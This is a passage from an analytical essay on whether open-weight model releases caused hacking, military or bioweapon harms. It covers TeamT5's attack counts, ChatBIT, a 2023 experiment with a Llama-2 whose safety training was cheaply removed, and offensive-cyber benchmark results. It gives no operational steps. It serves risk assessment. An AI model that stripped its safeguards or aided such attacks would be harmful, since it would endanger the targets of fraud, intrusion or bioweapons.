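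The study therefore connects LLaMA to tools that could help with some of the crimes the senators feared, but not to a victim. It would also have missed a spammer who ran the model at home. The senators had asked Meta for its records on LLaMA's use in fraud and spam campaigns against users of Meta's platforms, and those records were probably the right place to look.

### TeamT5's doubling

Unlike the senators, who were looking ahead, TeamT5 made a claim about the past. It said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving work to AI. Judging whether AI explains the increase requires knowing which periods TeamT5 compared, how it counted attacks and which model it meant. None of this is in the full Bloomberg text, as NDTV carried it. An "attack" might be one email, one attempted break-in or a campaign lasting months, and "since they began" might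 mean a different date for each group.

Bloomberg does not name a version of DeepSeek's model either. DeepSeek had been publishing weights since November 2023, so at least one release almost certainly came before the use that TeamT5 saw in its logs. The premise about timing is therefore probably true of DeepSeek's models in general, but it cannot be tested for any particular release.

Later accounts were more definite than the original. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* reported that the hackers were "now able to launch" more than twice as many attacks, which turns a count into a claim about ability. Miranda (2026), in *Esta IA es la favorita de los hackers para realizar ciberataques*, wrote that the doubling dated from when the groups adopted DeepSeek, whereas Bloomberg had written about AI in general. The article also links its mention of the model to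 a piece about DeepSeek V4, so a reader could easily conclude that V4's release had doubled Chinese hacking. Hunt.io did find attackers using a version of V4 that summer, but they were not necessarily the groups TeamT5 was counting.

The missing periods matter because anything that grows steadily will double eventually. If attacks grow by 10 percent a month, the doubling time is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.10} \approx 7.3 \text{ months}$$

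so 100 attacks a month become 195 after seven months and 214 after eight, with no help from any release. Averaging doesn't remove the problem. Under the same growth, the average for any eight months is 2.14 times the average for the eight months before, wherever the analyst puts the dividing line. At 5 percent a month, doubling takes a little over 14 months.

Chinese hacking was already growing before 2026. The American security company CrowdStrike reported a 150 percent rise in China-linked espionage attacks in 2024 and a 38 percent rise in China-linked activity in 2025. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the total grew 3.45-fold in two years, or doubled about every 13 months. Another doubling in about a year would then fit the existing trend, but a doubling in three months would need an explanation.

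The choice of starting year can make a model release seem responsible for a rise in attacks that came before it. According to Taipei Times (2026), Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 1.23 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against critical infrastructure in 2023, 2.46 million in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. The average doubled in 2024, but DeepSeek released V3 only in the last week of that year and R1 the following January. In 2025, attempts grew by only 6 percent. BusinessWorld's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025* also reports a 113 percent rise since 2023. Someone who compared only 2023 with 2025 could accurately say that attacks had more than doubled and blame R1, even though nearly all of the rise came before its release.

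These figures don't refute TeamT5, which may have counted something else and may have been describing 2026. Whether the count rises or falls can depend on what is counted. TechNadu's *Taiwan Cyber Incidents in 2025* reports 726 incidents at Taiwanese government agencies that year, 29 fewer than in 2024, although attempts against infrastructure rose.

Better detection is another possible explanation. CrowdStrike identified seven new China-linked groups in 2024, and a group's attacks can enter the count for such groups only after someone has recognised it. TeamT5 had itself obtained scripts and logs in recent months, which may have let it see attacks it would previously have missed. Counting by group is also difficult because, as RIA's *Cyber menu 2025* explains, Chinese groups share tools. (RIA is Estonia's state cybersecurity agency.)

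AI could also bias the count downward. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes SilkParasite, a spy group that used seven families of remote-access malware in several programming languages, apparently with AI's help. Such variety makes it harder to see that one group is behind several attacks. A firm that counts only attacks it can assign to a known group might therefore record fewer of them even as AI makes the group more productive.

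The groups may also have had new orders. Focus Taiwan reported that attacks on the island's infrastructure in 2025 peaked around the first anniversary of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration, and BusinessWorld reported that some coincided with Chinese military drills. A government that wants to put more pressure on Taiwan can order more attacks and buy better tools in the same month. Attacks would then increase as the tools improved, even if the tools contributed little to the increase.

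The remaining possible causes are other models and other software. The hackers TeamT5 described did not rely on DeepSeek alone. Hunt.io found operators using Claude Code and DeepSeek in the same campaign. The hacking-software company in Bloomberg's story, which had about ten employees, sold its products to at least four groups for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). Buying such a product might raise a group's output even if the group itself never used a language model.

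### What an interrupted time series adds

Researchers who study new laws or public health measures often face the same difficulty, and one of their standard tools is the interrupted time series. The analyst estimates the trend before an event, projects it forward, and tests whether the later figures depart from the projection. For monthly counts of attacks, a simple version is

$$\ln Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t + e_t$$

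Here $Y_t$ is the number of attacks in month $t$ and $T$ is the month of the release. $D_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient $b$ is the growth rate before the release, $c$ is a sudden jump at the release, $d$ is a change in that rate from then on, and $e_t$ is random variation. The logarithm turns steady percentage growth into a straight line.

Suppose attacks have been growing by 10 percent a month and have reached 100 a month when a developer publishes a model. Eight months later there are 260 a month. In a before-and-after comparison, the release appears to have added 160 attacks a month. But at the earlier growth rate there would have been 214 anyway, which leaves only 46 to explain. The analyst then checks whether 46 is larger than the usual variation around the trend.

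The method needs many observations from before the release, but only two of Taiwan's three annual figures precede R1. The 2025 figure was 47 percent below the 4.92 million attempts a day expected if attempts had doubled again. It was 29 percent below the 3.69 million expected if they had instead risen by the same number as the year before. Neither gap is good evidence that R1 reduced Chinese hacking, because two points fit a trend of almost any shape.

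Comparing trends in different kinds of attack helps test some of the rival explanations. The National Security Bureau classed 57 percent of Chinese hacking operations in 2025 as exploitation of hardware and software flaws, and 21 percent as floods of traffic meant to knock systems offline. A model good at writing exploit code should increase the first kind more than the second, whereas a general order to put pressure on Taiwan would probably increase both. Monthly counts of each kind could show which pattern occurred.

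Even good monthly data cannot separate the effects of releases that come close together. LLaMA leaked on 3 March 2023, Stanford presented Alpaca on 13 March and OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March. A jump in phishing that month would fit all three events equally well. DeepSeek alone published new versions of its main language models in December 2024 and in January, March, May, August, September and December 2025. An analyst can give each release its own term in the equation, but when releases are only a month or two apart, the data can fit very different ways of dividing the same rise among them. Weekly counts would help only if criminals took up each model within days.

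Criminals usually don't start using a model as soon as it is released, because they have to hear about it, set it up, learn what it does well and fit it into their work. In August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, Uren called SilkParasite the first compelling example he had seen of a competent spy group building AI into its working practices. So the lack of a jump in the month after a release is poor evidence that the release had no effect. The coefficient $d$ allows for a gradual effect, and an analyst can also move the expected break to a later month.

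But the longer the delay the analyst allows, the more time other causes have to affect the number of attacks. If attacks were already growing by 10 percent a month, they would triple in 12 months without any new release. A rise in September 2025 could be the effect of DeepSeek's August release after one month, its May release after four, or R1 after eight. Someone who chooses the delay after seeing the figures can therefore find a release to blame for almost any increase. The analyst should set the delay before looking at the figures, ideally using evidence of when criminals started using the model.

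TeamT5 may have that evidence. Its comparison starts from when the groups adopted AI rather than from a release date, so slow adoption is less of a problem. If its logs show when each group began using AI, TeamT5 could check whether attacks rose soon after each date, and whether they rose as much among groups that had not yet started. That would be much more informative than the doubling alone, though a group might have adopted AI because it had just been ordered to attack more.

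## Whether the model could have made the difference

Even when a release comes before a harm, the model may have been too weak to contribute to it. The sixth premise, that the model's abilities contributed, depends on the model, the task and the user together. Suppose every step of a crime had a difficulty on a single scale. Let $d$ be the difficulty of the step in question, $u$ the hardest step the user can manage alone, and $m$ the hardest step the same user can manage with the model. The model makes the step possible only if

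$$u < d \leq m$$

If $d$ is greater than $m$, the user fails even with the model's help. If $d$ is no greater than $u$, the user could have done the step alone, though the model may still add to the harm by saving that user time or money.

Real skills don't fit on one scale, but the inequality makes two opposite errors easier to see, both forms of capability mismatch. One is to credit a weak model with work it could not do, which overestimates $m$. The other is to dismiss a strong model because a weaker predecessor failed, which uses an old value of $m$ for a new model.

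### ChatBIT

In early November 2024, the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. The article drew on a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The six had trained Llama further to hold conversations and answer questions on military subjects. They intended the tool to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions.

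Copies of the story differ on which Llama this was. One names Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. In the copy that the South African paper Daily Maverick ran, Pomfret and Pang also name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* gives only "Llama 13B". The two models are the same size and came out five months apart, so the confusion matters little for what ChatBIT could do. It matters more for blame, because only the original LLaMA leaked.

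ChatBIT's developers used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) used to train most models, and doubted that the researchers had achieved much. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the developers needed the records only to adapt Llama, which Meta had already trained, and Stanford had adapted LLaMA into Alpaca with about 52,000 examples. But training on this scale mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned, so ChatBIT's general ability was probably close to that of the Llama model it was built on.

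There is little evidence of what ChatBIT could do. Its developers wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had defined performance, and the percentage means little without a named test. They also did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The paper describes the uses that sound most alarming, strategic planning and command decisions, as things to explore in future.

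Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy, which is true but has no bearing on whether the model helped. A spokesperson added that the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That reply combines a claim about what the model could do with a claim about what China would have done anyway. Calling the model "outdated" is weak support for the first claim. Fortune (2024) was right that the 13B model was far from cutting-edge, but sorting and summarising documents may not require a model that is.

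The case is good evidence that the model was used. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, called it the first substantial evidence that PLA experts had been systematically studying open models and trying to exploit them. Other papers support Cheung's view. Two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company with ties to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies, and another paper described how police could use Llama to process large amounts of data.

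Showing that ChatBIT gave a military advantage would require evidence that officers used it and that they handled intelligence faster or more accurately with it than without it. Reuters reported no such comparison, and no harm traceable to the tool. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, still cited the case to argue for regulating military uses of open models. It described ChatBIT as "designed to support military operations", which is accurate about the design, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about performance.

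ChatBIT's results came from a 13-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence of what the same researchers could do with a larger one. Meta had published a Llama with 405 billion parameters, about 30 times as many, in July 2024, a few months before the Reuters story appeared. Concluding from ChatBIT that open-weight models are useless to an army would therefore be the opposite error.

### The pandemic argument of 2023

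The argument that open weights would help terrorists cause a pandemic is harder to judge, because its proponents were mostly talking about models that did not exist yet. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tried to support it with an experiment. They recruited 17 people around Boston, some with no background in biology and others doing graduate work in it, and gave each of them one to three hours to play a would-be terrorist trying to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus.

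The participants put their questions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B. The "Base" version was the chat model with its safety training intact. Outside developers had trained the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and Gopal and colleagues had trained it further on virology papers. Participants had to state the malicious purpose openly. This was meant to simulate a future model with reliable safeguards, since even an imperfectly protected model should refuse someone who announces a plan for mass murder.

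Base nearly always refused openly malicious requests, and Spicy nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. None obtained all the information they needed, although one came very close. Gopal and colleagues then questioned Spicy themselves and got every item on their checklist in less than an hour. They could do so because they had written the checklist and knew which answers to ignore. A participant who could not recognise Spicy's invented references and wrong facts lost a lot of time to them.

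The experiment provides good evidence that safeguards on published weights are cheap to remove. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on training Llama-2-70B, and the training that made it compliant cost $200. But the experiment could not measure whether the model increased anyone's ability, because every participant had both models and could also search the web, and no group had only the web. Gopal and colleagues therefore observed something about $m$ in the inequality but nothing about $u$. Their checklist also covered only information, not the laboratory skill that a real attempt would require.

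The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, argued that this gap ran through much of the literature. 1a3orn followed every citation for biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some led to background material about AI in chemistry, and others to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had judged, after more than 150 hours of testing with experts, that unprotected models could help a bad actor work faster than with internet access alone, but it had not published the data. One cited paper on biological misuse did not establish how much better language models were than search engines.

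The remaining experimental evidence came from an earlier study, which shared two authors with Gopal's, in which students without scientific training questioned several chatbots about causing a pandemic. It too had no group that used only a search engine, and the paper did not discuss how much the students could have found with one. Yet several policy documents cited it as evidence that chatbots would make biological weapons easier to obtain. Readers might have assumed from the many footnotes that there were many experiments, but most of the relevant footnotes led back to this one study, which could not show whether the chatbots had made a difference.

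1a3orn proposed two tests for any such argument. The "principle of substitution" calls for evidence that the model provides something people cannot easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" calls for evidence that a lack of this information is what prevents people from building the weapon. The second test is a version of the sixth premise. If the main obstacle is materials or practical skill, a model that replaces textbooks removes only a small part of the difficulty.

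The essay discusses Gopal's experiment separately because the paper appeared while 1a3orn was writing. Critics had objected that Gopal and colleagues trained Spicy on public virology papers and then blamed the model for containing that information. In a revised version, Gopal and colleagues wrote that this training had not appreciably improved Spicy, but they gave no before-and-after results. 1a3orn was right to object to this omission. The essay's suggestion that a funder may have paid for a predetermined conclusion is much weaker, since a pattern of grants cannot show whether an experiment was sound. As readers pointed out in the comments, the policy paper states in a footnote that it does not claim existing models were already too risky.

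One of Gopal's co-authors accepted part of the criticism. The team had considered including a group that used only Google but decided against it. The co-author agreed that the paper therefore did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but defended its main claim about later models. Gopal and colleagues had written that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open access does more harm than good, and that future models would. They also denied that their argument depended on secret information. A model can explain the steps and answer follow-up questions as a patient tutor would, which may help someone who could never make use of the same facts scattered across journals.

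Gopal and colleagues argue that developers cannot keep safeguards on weights they have published, and that future models will be able to teach people well enough to matter. The hackathon supports the first claim well but the second hardly at all. They are inconsistent about the strength of their evidence, writing in the abstract that the results "suggest" that publishing the weights of future models will spread the means to acquire biological weapons, but in the discussion that the findings "demonstrate" it. No experiment on Llama 2 could demonstrate what a much stronger model would do.

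1a3orn's critique has the same limit. It showed that the evidence in 2023 was poor, but that is not evidence that the models of 2026 are harmless. Anthropic expected serious risks within two to three years, and that period has now passed. The way to settle the question is therefore to test current models, preferably in randomised trials that include the missing group.

### How long a reassuring result lasts

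A finding that the best open-weight model cannot do something holds only until someone releases a better one. The capability lag gives a rough idea of how long that will take, because it measures how far open-weight models trail the closed models that have already been tested.

The most detailed public measurement of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched them to closed models that had performed about as well, and concluded that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

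The first part of the evaluation was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a badly designed cipher. AISI classed 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

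In the second part, the models tried to attack simulated company networks. The main one, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even when it was new. So the range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek lagged on the longer attacks.

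AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also warned against applying the results outside hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tests. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but overall level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. By CAISI's measure, the lag was therefore four months for hacking and six months overall.

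The research group Epoch AI found the reverse, that open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Its hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which compared models on the group's index of hacking tests. Its general figure dates from May. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked only at overall scores and counted the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved.

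| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
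| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

People can quote the 93 days to make open models look nearly level with closed ones, or the seven months to make them look far behind. Neither number is wrong, but the hacking figures are the relevant ones for an argument about hacking. Barry's figure doesn't show that the gap widened again after July, because Barry used different tests and a different model.

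A steady lag can also be mistaken for a steady level of danger. If $C(t)$ is the ability of the best closed model at time $t$ and $L$ is the lag, the ability of the best open-weight model is roughly

$$O(t) = C(t - L)$$

So a sudden improvement in closed models can be expected to appear in open-weight models $L$ months later, without any change in the lag. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put comparable open-weight models between August and November. In July AISI deliberately avoided predicting this, because it was uncertain whether open developers would repeat the jump.

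Open models appear to have kept pace with closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a December update, reports that the gap "has broadly held" while open models have improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October but published the weights in November, so the lag was about four months for people who used its hosted service and five for anyone who needed the weights.

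Some reassuring statements become outdated even faster. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking exercises. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that closed models began to solve some of the exercises early in 2026 and that the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so by the summer. A policy paper that cited the zero scores in December would have been correct at the time but out of date within about half a year. Lambert, who had played down the hacking risk from open models, publicly reconsidered that view in October 2026 after a series of serious software flaws became public.

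An analyst who cites a test should name the exact model and the date, and check whether a stronger open-weight model had come out before the harm occurred. For example, the July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 are a lower limit on what open-weight models could do at the time of a hack in November 2026, but they are irrelevant to a hack in May 2026, because GLM-5.2 did not yet exist.

### From a test score to an attack

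A high score on these tests shows that a model could contribute to an attack under test conditions, which are easier for an attacker than those on most real networks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the release of its weights. The model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help. But they listed several differences between the test and a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to gain. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a path to the goal exists.

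One success in ten is hard to interpret for another reason. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Suppose it is 10 percent, and a criminal sends the model against ten similar networks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

An unreliable model may be quite useful to criminals who don't care which company they attack, but of little use to spies who are targeting one particular ministry and will alert its staff if they fail.

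Price matters for the same reason. AISI estimated that a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the obstacle, and an average score can hide whether it does. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But much of Kimi K3's score came from partial progress. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 cases, whereas the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.

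Scores can also understate the danger, because these tests measure a model working alone. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. A person working with the model might have completed that step in minutes and let the model continue. A model that fails a test may still have contributed to a crime in which a human did the difficult part.

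A high score also doesn't prove that the attackers needed the model. Of AISI's 70 tasks, 43 are at the apprentice level or below, and an experienced hacker could do most of those unaided. Solving one with GLM-5.2 gives a novice a new ability but only saves a professional a few hours. The state-affiliated groups that TeamT5 watched were breaking into networks long before language models could write exploits, so the model's likely contribution to their work is speed or volume. That contribution could be large, but a test of what the model can do on its own doesn't measure it.

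An open model and a closed model with equal scores may differ greatly in how useful they are to a criminal. CAISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it exploit work without stating one. The capability lag measures when an ability becomes available in open weights, and is weak evidence of how easily criminals could already use the same ability in a closed model.

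The most direct evidence for the sixth premise would come from an attacker's own machine, such as a log in which someone fails at a step, gives it to the model, and gets in with what the model wrote. The Zhuhai hacker's files show almost the opposite, since the model's attempts failed and his own succeeded.

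## What would have happened without the release

A criminal can use a model to carry out part of a crime without the model adding to the harm, because the criminal might have done the same work with another tool. The seventh premise concerns that alternative, and testing it depends mostly on the baseline, meaning the tools people would have had instead.

### The marginal risk framework

The best-known procedure for this comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They based it on threat modelling, a method security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

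1. Name the threat: one kind of misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and their method.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk that open models add to what steps 2 and 3 describe.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
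6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model may write phishing emails well, but people wrote convincing ones before language models existed, and filters catch many malicious messages whoever wrote them. The marginal risk is the fraud from messages that nobody would otherwise have sent, or that succeed only because a model wrote them. An analyst who stops after step 1 has shown that the model can write a phishing email, which is little evidence of how much fraud it adds.

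Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but it cannot show on its own that open models increased the risk. Gopal's experiment with would-be terrorists was one of the seven.

They also assessed the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse. They judged it low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders could use the same tools first. They knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models for this. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let people without technical skill depict a specific person.

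The finding about security flaws is out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a closed model, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a judgement about the open-weight models of early 2024 can't be relied on for current ones. The finding also depended on the assumption, stated in the paper, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

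The evidence on biological weapons is out of date too. The paper cites two studies from 2024 in which a language model did not significantly increase access to dangerous information compared with the internet alone. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Anthropic was therefore no longer relying on results like those from 2024, though this doesn't prove that the model would have helped a terrorist.

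In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. They add that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because other people can train the model further. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

### Choosing a baseline

An analyst can compare a release with at least four alternatives: web search and human help, closed models, earlier open-weight models, or the model a rival would have published next.

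Web search and human help are a sensible baseline for measuring the effect of AI as a whole. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice, and then estimates what the models add. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this kind of baseline pre-AI and contrasts it with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers are inconsistent about specifying which baseline they use.

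Closed models are only a partial substitute, since their safeguards stop some people and not others. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. The right comparison is with the safeguards as they work in practice, including the ways people have found to bypass them.

Earlier open-weight models are usually the most relevant baseline for a single release, because nobody can withdraw them. A rival's next model is the most speculative baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

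The LameHug malware used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write its commands. How much the model's release contributed to the harm depends on the baseline and on how the harm is described. The hackers could have written the one-line Windows commands themselves, so compared with human skill, the release probably added little to the theft of documents. But malware that gets its commands from a language model could not have existed without one. Compared with earlier open-weight programming models, the release probably added little under either description, because the task was so easy. Alibaba had also published its next generation of models, Qwen3, in April 2025, about three months before Ukraine's computer emergency response team identified the campaign.

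The answers differ more when the task is hard. Suppose an amateur with a newly released model has an 11 percent chance of breaking into a small company's network. The figures here are invented. Suppose also that the model never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. If the attack succeeds, the probability that the release was necessary is the increase in the chance of success due to the release, divided by 11 percent.

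| Baseline | Chance without the release | Added by the release | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and human help | 1% | 10 points | 91% |
| Equally able closed model that refuses half the time | 6% | 5 points | 45% |
| Best earlier open-weight model | 9% | 2 points | 18% |
| Rival's equally able open-weight model, already published | 11% | 0 points | 0% |

An advocate for either side can find a row that suits their case. But the closed-model row assumes that an amateur goes back to web search when the closed model refuses to help. That person could instead use the earlier open-weight model, which would make the chance without the release 10 percent and the amount added 1 point. A comparison meant to show whether this release caused this break-in should therefore include every tool the attacker could have used at the time. The 10 points in the top row measure the combined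 effect of all the models the attacker could have had, rather than the effect of this release.

### Five small steps

Suppose five developers publish open-weight models one after another. Each model is a little better than the last, and attackers always use the best one available. Their chance of success rises by two percentage points with each release, from 1 percent before the first to 11 percent after the fifth.

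Each developer can truthfully say that its release raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points. But if 1,000 attackers try once each, the five releases together raise the expected number of successful attacks from 10 to 110. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 3 points would have allowed all five.

Percentages can make the effect of later releases look even smaller. The first and fifth releases each add 20 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, but the first triples the attackers' chance of success, while the fifth raises it by only 22 percent. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends expressing added risk in absolute terms.

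The contribution of each release depends on how the analyst counts it:

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with web search | Effect of removing only this release now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 points | 2 points | 0 |
| Second | 2 points | 4 points | 0 |
| Third | 2 points | 6 points | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 points | 8 points | 0 |
| Fifth | 2 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Total | 10 points | 30 points | 2 points |

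The true increase is 10 points. Comparing every release with web search includes the whole increase but counts most of it several times, because the fifth developer is also blamed for the increase the first four had already caused. Removing one release at a time, as the but-for test requires, misses most of the increase because later models remain available. For example, if the third developer had never published anything, attackers today would still have the fifth model.

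The figures in the last column are valid only if the developers worked independently. If the fifth model were derived from the third, removing the third would also remove the fifth, and the chance would fall from 11 percent to 9.

### When several models would have been enough

Suppose three developers publish equivalent models in the same week, and each model alone would raise the chance of success from 1 percent to 11 percent. The chance would stay at 11 percent if any one developer withheld its model, and would fall back to 1 percent only if all three did. The harm is overdetermined, so no developer counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though the three releases together made a difference.

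In a case of pre-emption, a hacker who could use any of three models downloads one, writes an exploit with it and breaks in, and so never tries the other two. Logs would show that only the first model was used. Without it, the hacker would have used another and probably succeeded. An investigator could therefore correctly report that the first model wrote the exploit, even if a regulator correctly concluded that withholding it would probably not have prevented the attack. In a case of overdetermination without pre-emption, the hacker might use two models to attack the network at once, and both might get in. An investigator could not then use the logs to single out one model as the cause.

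Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law. A worker develops cancer after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mining company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the worker would still have been exposed at the other four. Courts in some jurisdictions would set aside the but-for test and hold every company liable, because applying it would leave the worker with nobody to sue.

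Overdetermination can also be partial. In a comment on the essay *Marginal risk is BS*, a reader imagined several developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. If anyone builds one, there is a 90 percent chance that it is not safe. With one developer, the risk of disaster is 72 percent. A second raises it to 86.4 percent and a third to 89.28 percent. The third developer adds less than 3 points to the risk, even though it is as reckless as the first.

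Two models with the same test score may not be interchangeable. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if a company is to lower its safeguards without changing the risk of misuse when a rival's model is equally capable. Criminals must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using both models together. The same conditions apply to releases, and Williams and colleagues doubt that all three usually hold. If a fifth of the attackers in the example know about only one of the three models, withholding that model lowers the overall chance of success from 11 percent to 9, whereas an analyst who relied on test scores would have estimated no effect.

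### Averaging over every order of release

When several causes jointly produce a total, economists sometimes divide it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Imagine adding the releases one at a time, note how much each adds when its turn comes, and repeat this for every possible order. The average is that release's share. For $n$ releases, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(\text{earlier releases and } i) - v(\text{earlier releases})\right]$$

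where $v$ is the increase in harm from a given set of releases.

Three equivalent models can be arranged in six orders. Each model comes first in two of them, where it adds 10 points, and adds nothing in the other four. Its share is the average, $20/6$, or about 3.3 points, and the three shares add up to 10.

In the five-step case, any of the five models could supply the first 2 points, so those points are split equally among all five. The next 2 are split equally among the four models that could supply them, the next 2 among three, and so on, until the last 2 go entirely to the fifth model, the only one that could supply them. The shares are 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.6 and 4.6 points, which add up to 10 apart from rounding. The earlier releases keep some responsibility even though removing any one of them now would change nothing.

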